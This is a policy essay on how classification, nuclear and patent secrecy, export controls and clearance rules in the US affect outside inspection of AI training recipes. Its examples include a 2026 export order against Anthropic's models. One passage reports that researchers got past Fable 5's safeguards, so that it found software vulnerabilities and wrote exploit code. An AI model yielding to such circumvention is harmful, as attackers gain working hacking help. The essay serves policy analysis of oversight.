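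The order is less clear about a company that gives an agency a copy of its recipe, for instance during a voluntary review. The agency controls its copy and its own analysis, and could probably classify the analysis. The order does not settle whether the company would then have to keep its original secret. A sensible reading is that it would not, because the company knew the method before the agency did and owes the agency nothing for it. Still, a company that expects inspections would be safer getting the agency to confirm this in writing before handing over the files.

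The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that no single item reveals. The government must still have a stake in the information, so the rule mainly affects contractors. It still complicates inspections, because inspectors need to check the records against one another, and an agency could clear each record separately and then object to the full set.

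A classified training method may stay secret for longer than it stays valuable. If officials cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the normal period is ten years, and they can extend it to 25. RAND's researchers thought some algorithmic insights gave an advantage for only weeks.

### Nuclear information is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, applies even to people with no connection to the government. Congress passed the first version in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which originally covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes such information as "born classified". It belongs to the category from the moment someone creates it, without any official decision and even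 if the government does not own or control it. Officials can only decide whether to release it.

Congress considered a narrower law, drafted in December 1945, that would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist writes that legislators found the boundary hard to draw, and the final Act controlled nearly everything about atomic energy. Anyone proposing a similar law for AI would find the boundary even harder to draw, because the techniques for training a hazardous agent overlap with those for training a customer-service assistant.

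The best-known test of the Act against a private author came in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer without a security clearance, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government sued to stop publication. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government argued that Morland's facts were publicly available but that nobody had published certain concepts together before. Judge Robert Warren had misgivings but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued.

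The government dropped the case that September, ending a ban of about six months, after a newspaper in Wisconsin published a letter containing much of the same information. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The appeals court never decided whether the ban was constitutional, so *United States v. The Progressive* is a weak precedent, a temporary order from one trial judge that does not bind other courts. But it shows that a judge may restrain someone who combined public facts, and a training recipe is often a combination of published techniques. It also shows that a court order can do little once other people have worked out the same thing.

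A general training recipe, such as a method for teaching a model to use software, is not Restricted Data because its subject is not nuclear. The Act could still affect an inspection if a developer trained a model on nuclear-weapons material or tested whether it could help design a bomb. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's answers could count as Restricted Data even if the model assembled them from public sources, and that the weights of an openly released model might count if users could extract such information from them. They are less sure about closed models, whose developers can filter the outputs. No court has applied the Act in this way.

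If they are right, sampled training episodes are the records most at risk. A developer might not know that one transcript among thousands contained a nuclear secret, because no official would have marked it. The Act also punishes people who receive Restricted Data if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Most inspectors would have neither the intent nor the belief. But according to Zhang and Henderson, Judge Warren appeared to infer the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. That reasoning would give a careful inspector less protection than the Act's wording suggests. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping nuclear tests out of the files it expects to share.

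### Patent secrecy reaches only those who apply

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar a patent applicant from disclosing an invention, even if the invention is entirely private. The Patent Office refers sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and cannot lift it until the agency agrees. While the order is in force, the inventor gets no patent and can go to prison for deliberately disclosing the invention.

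The standard for a patent secrecy order is easier for officials to meet than the one for ordinary classification, because they do not have to identify or describe the damage. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that the main defence board for patents had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation but rarely succeeded. The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, and had denied ten and settled eight.

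One example from the report fits AI surprisingly well. During the Second World War the US Navy developed a paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. Its patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to work out, within a reasonable time, how to make it. A patent application was different because it "tells the complete story". A finished model is a little like the barrel of paint, and its training recipe is like the application. (The comparison is imperfect, since rivals can train on a model's outputs.)

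A company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. The committee said private inventors had to choose between publishing without ownership protection and risking government confiscation of their ideas. AI developers can instead keep their training methods as trade secrets, and many already do. A patent application also usually describes only one technique, so a secrecy order on a more efficient way to compute rewards would cover that invention but give the company no reason to withhold its list of training environments.

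In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a device for enciphering data and received a secrecy order under the Act at the NSA's request. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order about two months later. The case shows that the Act can reach an academic with no secret contract. It shows little about whether such an order is constitutional, because the government withdrew it before a court could decide. Orders on other inventions lasted longer. In one case in the House report, the Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in place until 1975.

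### Voluntary review in cryptography

The dispute over Davida's device was part of a larger argument about academic research on codes. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, had raised the possibility of legal powers over cryptography like those over atomic energy. The American Council on Education convened a group of academics that also included the NSA's top lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended a milder arrangement, in which authors would voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

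American physicists had accepted a similar arrangement in 1940. Under a procedure run by Gregory Breit, authors submitted papers on nuclear fission to a committee, which circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Journals would publish the sensitive papers later with the original date, so that authors kept credit. Quist notes that scientists set this up without government urging. An earlier attempt in 1939 had failed, partly because it was hard to communicate with the leading French group. Voluntary secrecy seems to depend on a small field whose members share a fear. The physicists feared Nazi Germany, while academic cryptographers in 1981 had no comparable enemy.

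A voluntary scheme does not make a training method classified. A developer that has promised an agency not to discuss its methods may have a reason to withhold them from an inspector, but it cannot call them classified on that basis alone. The same would be true of the NSA's 2026 proposals for clearances and a first look at code-breaking results, unless the government made them binding.

The clearances could matter more than the review, because people who accept a clearance also sign a nondisclosure agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, even though the government did not claim that his book contained classified information. An AI engineer who signed a similar promise might need permission before speaking to an inspector, even about unclassified work.

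### A new law and the First Amendment

The remaining possibility is a new law that covers AI research directly. The fullest legal case for one, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), comes from people worried about safety. It examines two policies for constraining dangerous AI: requiring government approval before companies release models, and classifying AI research. Alex Mark worked at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which work on reducing risks from AI. Scher also co-wrote one of the reports on verifying AI agreements that proposed compute accounting. Mark and Scher say they do not specifically endorse prioritizing these policies, but they call both sound.

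Mark and Scher favor secrecy mainly because published research could help someone build a system that escapes human control or help malicious people misuse one. They also mention competition with other countries, but Aschenbrenner's main reason was to protect an American lead. They compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and propose that certain agencies be able to classify AI research even when it happens outside government. Researchers could then publish their findings only after the government declassified them.

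Mark and Scher accept that such a law would face a serious constitutional obstacle. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly, so they would expect a court to treat classification as a "classic prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War.

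Mark and Scher also think that the agencies could not act alone. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. The Atomic Energy Act would be the precedent. The need for authority from Congress also limits what a president could do by rewriting Executive Order 13526. The president could remove the requirement of a government stake without Congress, but a court would probably ask what law allowed the president to silence a company that had never worked for the government.

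The First Amendment may also limit the government's power to classify a private training method. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a dispute from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, because the rules treated encryption as a munition. A federal trial court held that his source code, the form that programmers write and read, was protected speech. An appeals panel agreed, but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that machines run. The appeals court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, which left the question open. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights. If so, the algorithms that their classification scheme would hide have the strongest protection.

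### How well the argument fits the cases

*The Progressive* helps Mark and Scher more than it may seem to. Judge Warren worried that Morland's article could help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, although this would still take a large industrial effort and he did not think the article would let a reader build one at home. A government lawyer could argue that a training recipe is similar, since it is useless without a data centre but speeds up the work of anyone who has one. If a judge accepted that the threat from the article was immediate enough, another might accept the same about a recipe.

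Nobody disputed that hydrogen bombs could kill millions of people, and Congress had already passed a law on the subject. With a general training recipe, by contrast, a judge would have to accept that someone would copy it, that the resulting model would be dangerous, that safeguards would fail and that the harm would be irreparable. Experts disagree about several of these points. A law confined to recipes for specific skills, such as breaking encryption or designing pathogens, would have a better chance in court, because the government could point to a particular harm. A law covering all agentic reinforcement learning would probably be much harder to defend.

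The history of nuclear secrecy is also limited support, because it is hard to say how much of the success came from hiding information and how much from controlling material. Mark and Scher observe that only nine states have nuclear weapons, with no well-known reports of anyone else having them, and suggest that secrecy may have contributed. But enriched uranium and plutonium are also difficult to make and comparatively easy to guard. The AI equivalent of controlling material would be controlling chips, which does not require anyone to hide training recipes from inspectors.

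Classification could also come too late. Developers have already published detailed recipes for training agents, whereas the main American research on plutonium and bomb design was secret almost from the start. Mark and Scher themselves warn, when discussing approval rules, that agency procedures may be too slow for AI. If an agency took two years to define a secret method, most laboratories might be using it by then.

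The more basic difficulty for inspections is that the First Amendment protects people who want to speak. Morland, Davida and Bernstein all wanted to publish their work and objected when the government stopped them. A company that earns money from its training method may be happy for the state to keep it secret, and would then have no reason to sue. The inspector could sue instead, but American courts have generally been reluctant to recognise a constitutional right to information from someone unwilling to provide it. Constitutional limits on classification would therefore help most where a developer wants to cooperate with inspectors and the government forbids it.

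Secrecy could also undermine the other half of Mark and Scher's plan, approval before release, which works only if a regulator can examine how a developer built and tested a model. Under a classification law, a domestic agency with cleared staff could do that, but a foreign inspector or an independent researcher without a clearance could not unless Congress wrote an exception. Safety advocates who want both secrecy and international verification should ask for that exception in the original law, because an agency used to excluding outsiders is unlikely to volunteer it later.

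### Working out whether a recipe is classified

An inspector can check a claim of classification with five questions, applied to each record separately:

1. Does the record contain information on nuclear weapons, or on producing or using fissionable material? If so, that part may be Restricted Data, whoever paid for it.
2. Does the government own the recipe, did someone develop it for the government, or does a contract give an agency control over it? If so, an official could have classified it, and the inspector should ask whether one actually did.
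3. Does the record reveal classified information that the developer received from an agency? If so, that part needs the same protection as the original.
4. Has the Patent Office issued a secrecy order? If so, the order covers the invention described in the application.
5. Has Congress passed a law that classifies AI research? It had not done so by early December 2026.

If every answer is no, the record is not classified. The developer may still refuse to show it, citing trade secrecy or export control, but those are separate claims with their own remedies. The table applies the questions to three recipes.

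| | Privately funded | Built under a defence contract | Developed in a national laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear information | Unlikely, except in nuclear data or tests | Depends on the project | More likely, especially in weapons laboratories |
| Government stake | None | Yes for the contract work; the terms decide the rest | Yes |
| Classified material from an agency | Possible after a classified test | Likely on secret projects | Possible |
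| Patent secrecy order | Only if the company applied for a patent | Only if someone applied for a patent | Only if someone applied for a patent |
| Likely result | Not classified, apart from isolated pieces | Partly or wholly classifiable | Wholly classifiable, but not automatically classified |

Suppose a privately funded recipe for a coding agent uses 100 training environments, and the developer built one of them from the results of a classified hacking test. The developer may have to withhold that environment, its reward code and any episodes run in it, but would have no basis in classification law for withholding the other 99. An inspector could probably recognise agentic training from the records of those 99.

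With the defence contract, what the agency can classify depends largely on when the company developed each part. Suppose the company trained the general agent in January with its own money and signed a contract in June to adapt the agent for planning supply routes. The agency can classify the June work, but it would need a further right, such as a contract term covering the whole system, to classify the January work. Dated copies of the recipe from before the contract would help the inspector separate the two, and a company that expects inspections should keep them. If the agency paid for the agent from the beginning, there may be no private part to inspect.

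National laboratories are the simplest legal case because their staff work for the government or for a contractor that runs the laboratory for it. Even there, a training recipe is classified only if an official decides to classify it or it contains Restricted Data, and the laboratories publish a great deal of unclassified research. Shared projects will be harder cases. The Energy Department is setting up a platform to train scientific foundation models, which are large general-purpose models for research. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the platform may combine data from across the federal government with contributions from outside researchers, under controlled access. The department must also track where its initial data and models came from, which could help an inspector tell public contributions from private ones. A company that brings its own training method to such a platform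 should agree in advance whether the department gains control over the method, because that could determine whether an official may later classify it.

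## Who may still inspect under clearance and nationality rules

Some people can inspect AI training methods even under a lawful secrecy order. Classification excludes everyone without a clearance, while export control mainly affects foreigners. An American auditor without a clearance could study export-controlled reward code, but could not lawfully see it once an official had classified it.

### How an inspector gets a clearance

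Anyone applying for a US clearance needs a federal agency or an approved contractor as a sponsor, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for government contractors. For an independent auditor, the most likely sponsors are the agency that wants the training method kept secret and the contractor that trained the model. Either could decline to sponsor a known critic. A law that creates inspectors should therefore name an agency that must sponsor them, preferably one with no AI programs of its own.

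Applicants for a security clearance normally have to be US citizens. In rare cases an agency can give a non-citizen with unusual expertise limited access to classified information, but not to anything marked Top Secret.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates most applicants, and officials then decide whether to trust each person, a stage called adjudication. Published waiting times vary because they count different cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, an official progress report, covers the whole government but leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026) gives DCSA's numbers for contractors, also without the slowest tenth. ClearanceJobs later reported that DCSA had switched to averaging all cases by about September 2026.

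| Source and period | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance Accountability Council, October to December 2025 | Whole government, fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| ClearanceJobs, same quarter | Contractors, fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| ClearanceJobs, about September 2026 | Average of all cases | 176 days for investigation and adjudication | 243 days |
| Government target, as given by USFCR | All | 40 days | 75 days |

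All these figures call for some caution. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate. About a third of it was off by more than 20%.

The 243-day average is probably the best guide for planning, because it includes the slow cases. If a sponsor had applied for an auditor's clearance on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released its model Fable 5, an average case would finish in early February 2027, about five months after Anthropic released the next version on 1 September. An inspection body therefore has to clear its people long before it knows which model they will examine. Hiring more investigators would solve only part of the problem, since adjudication now takes longer than investigation (126 days against 97 for Top Secret).

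A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but officials must still decide whether that person may see a particular one. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. It defines need to know as an official finding that the person requires the information for a lawful and authorised governmental function. A professor who still holds a clearance from earlier government work would not meet that definition when auditing a model for a charity. Officials decide need to know one secret at a time, so they could show a cleared inspector the data manifest and refuse the reward code without finding any fault with the inspector. Such a refusal would be harder to justify if a law authorised the inspection and listed the records it covers.

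Classified records also have to stay in approved rooms. For the most sensitive material, these are shielded facilities where visitors leave their phones and laptops outside, and notes made inside usually stay there until an official has reviewed them. An inspector can easily read an environment list there, but training episodes are much harder to inspect because sampling and searching them requires software. If the room has no suitable computers, an inspector could have lawful access to all six records but no practical way to check them against each other.

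The government may also review what the inspector publishes. People admitted to the most sensitive intelligence compartments promise to submit related writings before publication, and the standard agreement gives the government 30 working days to respond. Reviewers are supposed to remove only secrets, but the government could lawfully hold back a finding that a company trained a forbidden agent if the finding rested entirely on classified records. It would help to settle the wording of possible findings before the inspection starts, while nobody knows which one will apply.

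### When showing someone a record counts as an export

How export law applies to an inspection depends on the inspector's nationality. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for civilian technology with possible military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the deemed-export rule to technology and source code, and counts conversation, written exchange and "visual or other inspection" as release. If a foreign inspector reads reward code on a company's screen in San Francisco, the code therefore counts as exported to her home country, even if she copies nothing.

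US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt from the deemed-export rules, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. For someone with two foreign nationalities, BIS generally goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, as its *Deemed exports* explains, so an engineer born in China who later became Canadian would usually count as Canadian. If someone's status is uncertain, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

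The parallel rules on arms exports count international organisations and foreign governments as foreign persons (eCFR, *Foreign person*). A treaty body could therefore need a licence even if it sent an American inspector, because the inspector would report back to it.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items. Anything else within its jurisdiction falls into a class called EAR99, which companies can send to most countries without a licence. A general recipe for training a commercial agent probably belongs in that class today, but BIS can write to a single company to say that it now needs a licence.

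The rules do not apply to published information that anyone can obtain without restriction. This exemption covers the recipes that developers have released for models such as Avalon and Nemotron, as well as manuscripts that a developer sends to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers before publication. Fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, is also exempt if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons.

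Neither exception helps an inspector much at a company with closed models. Once a company decides to keep its results proprietary, those results come under the rules, even if they began as fundamental research. A university group that lets a sponsor block publication can also lose the fundamental research exception until the restriction ends. But work that goes through voluntary US government review still qualifies once the researchers release it in line with the review.

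The rules do allow a company to store unclassified files abroad without this counting as an export, provided it encrypts them to a set standard, gives no third party the key and avoids countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A developer could, for example, leave an encrypted copy of its training records on servers in Switzerland and apply for a licence before decrypting it for foreign inspectors. The inspectors could then confirm that nobody had changed the records since they were stored, but not that the records were accurate.

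### The order of 12 June 2026

The clearest example of these powers in use is the order against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued three days after their release. The two shared an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

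Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence to send the models anywhere in the world or to any foreign person "wherever located". The stated fear was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

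Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign staff, so a foreign engineer who had worked on Fable 5 all spring could no longer lawfully use it without a licence. Americans still could, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone. An inspectorate would find nationality easier to check because it knows who its own staff are. The developer would still have difficulty, because foreign employees may have written the documents an inspector wants to discuss.

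On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Reddie reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The requirement still applied to Fable 5. Four days later he withdrew it for both models, including for deemed exports, in a statement that Miller quotes. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

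The exemption of 26 June is a useful model for inspections. Commerce exempted named organisations along with their foreign employees, so no one had to apply individually. An inspection body could ask for the same treatment, ideally in a standing rule that a new letter could not suddenly cancel.

American government testers had more access after the episode than before. Among other commitments, Anthropic promised them, but not foreign governments, expanded early access to its most capable new models and the safeguards around them, with its technical staff working alongside the testers.

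### How far the legal doubts would help an inspector

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government but dropped the case once the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

The main legal objection was that using a model over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* adds that in the 2011 opinion BIS even concluded that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licences for foreign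 IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not already have it.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, makes a similar argument from the wording of the rules. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why a similar possibility should make chatting with a model one.

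These arguments would help a customer far more than an inspector. Reward code is source code, and a data manifest is information about how to develop a model. Showing either to a foreigner looks like the kind of release the rules have long covered. According to the essay, access to model weights is probably also a release, and that would include access to saved checkpoints. On this point, a letter restricting a training recipe would have a stronger legal basis than the letter about Fable did.

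Some of the other objections would also apply to a recipe. The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet it covered every foreigner. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. A British auditor shut out by a similar order could raise both points, although the dispute might outlast the inspection.

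Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that letters of this kind do not necessarily go through the multi-department review that licences receive (S&P Global, 2026). He also warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that bypass the government's voluntary review. Even without a letter, that warning could lead a cautious developer to ask the US government for permission before showing training records to a foreigner, and to treat a slow answer as a refusal.

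How widely BIS might use this power depends on its reasons for using it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling only models that add to what adversaries can already do and controlling any model with a sensitive ability. The narrower policy would give Commerce little reason to restrict a company's version of a training method that others have published, while under the broader one it could restrict the training recipe for almost any capable agent. Anthropic argued from the narrower view, pointing out that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. The government has not said which policy it follows.

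### The 2025 rule on model weights

A more predictable approach had existed on paper since January 2025, when the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Government Accountability Office, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. It left out open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export closed weights to most places, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

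The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS sent a formal rule on the subject to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Because the announcement did not itself remove the regulation, the provision on weights was still in the official text in April. In the law firm Pillsbury's view, companies have had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

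For inspectors, the rule had clear advantages over the June letter. Anyone could read it, estimate whether it covered a model and apply for a licence in good time. It also treated allies better than other countries, while the letter treated a British safety tester the same as a Russian intelligence officer. However, the rule's new control on models covered weights, and neither the rule nor the letter gave guidance on training recipes.

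### Foreign testers lose and regain access

The June order cut off government testers in Europe, among others. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos early that month, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, more than two months after the order was lifted. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

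Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's civilian testing body, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had access. AISI did have access to a preview of Mythos, and in April it found that the preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

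A likely explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said this was because the developers were American and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, perhaps after the US government had finished its own tests.

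The administration then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that US developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the September request even though it seems to have had no legal force. Public reports mention no export letter, classification decision or clearance rule behind it. Anyone planning an inspection should therefore ask the developer about informal government requests as well as formal orders. A developer that withholds access because of a request alone does so by choice, and an inspection agreement could forbid it.

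All these cases concerned access to finished models. None of the reports mention a foreign tester asking for reward code, data manifests or other parts of a training recipe, so they don't show how the US government would respond to such a request. A government that hesitates to let its closest allies use a model would probably hesitate more to share the method for building one. But in June the government was worried that foreigners could immediately use the models for hacking. A recipe is no use for that without chips, data and months of work, and an inspector who reads part of one in a supervised room gains much less than a customer with full access to the model. The quick reversals also suggest that allies can win exceptions, at least when excluding them does visible harm.

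### Five would-be inspectors

Suppose an agreement permits narrow tools and forbids autonomous agents, and a US company says its new coding model is only a tool. Five people ask to see the six records of the training run: a US official with a clearance, an American auditor without one, a foreign employee of the auditor's firm who holds a work visa, a British tester from AISI, and a treaty inspector from a rival state.

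Each column of the table covers one ground for refusal. The export control column describes a case where a Commerce letter covers both the recipe and the weights. The classification column describes a case where the company built the recipe under a defence contract and an official has classified all of it, but not the weights. The rules could overlap, and foreigners might then lose more access than any one column shows.

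| Would-be inspector | Trade secrecy | Export control | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared US official | All six, if the company agrees or a law compels it | All six, on the same terms | All six, with need to know |
| Uncleared US auditor | All six, by contract | All six, by contract | Compute totals; tests on checkpoints |
| Foreign employee of the audit firm | All six, by contract | Compute totals; the other five with a licence | Compute totals; tests on checkpoints |
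| AISI tester | All six, by contract | Compute totals; the other five with a licence | Compute totals; tests on checkpoints; more if the US agrees to share |
| Treaty inspector from a rival state | Whatever the treaty obliges the company to show | Compute totals; a licence is unlikely unless the treaty provides for one | Compute totals; tests on checkpoints, if the host allows them |

The official has the best access in every column but may be able to disclose the least afterwards. If the training method is classified, she might have to report that the company broke the rule without revealing the evidence.

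Classification makes the biggest difference to the American auditor. If the training methods are unclassified, he can compare the reward code with sampled episodes and see directly whether the company rewarded the model for finishing long tasks on its own. Classification leaves him with only the total chip-hours and whatever he can learn by testing the checkpoints. He might find that the model works well over hundreds of steps, but he could not tell whether the company trained it to do so or a good harness brought out a general ability.

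His foreign colleague may be the firm's best specialist in reinforcement learning. Under trade secrecy only her expertise matters, but under an export letter the firm has to keep five of the records from her until a licence arrives. It also has to watch what her colleagues tell her, because explaining the reward code to her, even in conversation, would count as a release. They could probably tell her their conclusion, for example that most episodes ran to more than 200 steps, since that would teach her little about how to build the model. If she became a permanent resident, the export restriction would no longer apply to her, but she would still have no clearance.

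All five people could see the compute totals under either export control or classification, because the totals reveal little about technique and BIS would probably not treat them as controlled technology. A company might also be able to describe its training environments to foreigners in general terms, since the rules exempt "non-proprietary system descriptions". The Fable dispute left unresolved whether foreigners could query a checkpoint through the company's own interface. If BIS accepted that this was not an export, the AISI tester could do much of her usual work without a licence.

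A British inspector's clearance would not by itself give her access to classified American records. The United States shares secrets with close allies under security agreements, but the agency that holds a secret has to approve its release. Before travelling, an AISI team would need that approval for the particular records it planned to inspect.

A treaty inspector's access depends almost entirely on what the negotiators wrote into the treaty. Even if the United States agrees to inspections in principle, a company cannot hand over controlled records until the government issues a licence or Congress passes an exception. The host state might also have a right to refuse individual inspectors. If the negotiators overlook these restrictions, the inspector might learn how many chip-hours the company used but almost nothing about whether it trained an agent.

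### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would permanently place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026. It is one of three major proposals, none of which is law, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI.

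Resident evaluators could watch a training run as it happened, before the company's systems deleted working copies. A statute would assign their task, so they would have a strong claim to a need to know. If they were American citizens, export controls would not stop them from inspecting.

Clearance rules apply even if a bill does not mention them. An evaluator without a clearance may not see a company's classified test results or the files from its secret contracts, even when working on site. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer. That is more than twice the average wait for a Top Secret clearance, so the regulator could have evaluators cleared in time if it sponsored them soon after the law passed. The bill's final text should also say that evaluators without a clearance are barred only from classified files. Otherwise, a company with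 one secret contract might keep them away from all its training records.

If the regulator were part of the Commerce Department, the same department would examine training runs and decide, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which foreigners could see them. It might license foreign inspectors more readily because it understood the records, but it might also come to believe that no inspection besides its own was necessary.

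### Whether cleared officials are enough

There is a good case for relying on cleared American officials. They are the only people in the example who could see all six records whatever the reason for secrecy, and they can go to prison for leaking them. RAND's researchers listed consultants and sham research partnerships among the ways to steal methods, and a small cleared team gives spies fewer opportunities. For a purely domestic rule, such as an American law against certain kinds of agent, officials with good technical training could do most of the inspection.

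Government inspectors' independence is harder to secure, because the government is also a customer. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. An official who found that such a model broke a rule against autonomous agents would be reporting to a government that benefits from the violation. Congress could reduce this conflict by putting inspectors in a body that neither buys nor uses the models and letting them report directly to congressional committees. It could also clear some academics and private auditors in advance, and stop agencies from withdrawing a clearance because they dislike a finding.

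Relying only on Americans would also waste expertise. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said after the Mythos 5.1 episode that AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart, as The Next Web reported. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that a British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. These views are compatible, since AISI may be very good at testing and still be unable to count on access.

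The public also has little way to judge what cleared officials find. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the American review of new models, which uses a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act. The Act gives the AI Office published powers to request documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to carry out those evaluations, so outsiders can compare what the office does with what the law allows. The American approach may get better cooperation, since RUSI also notes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

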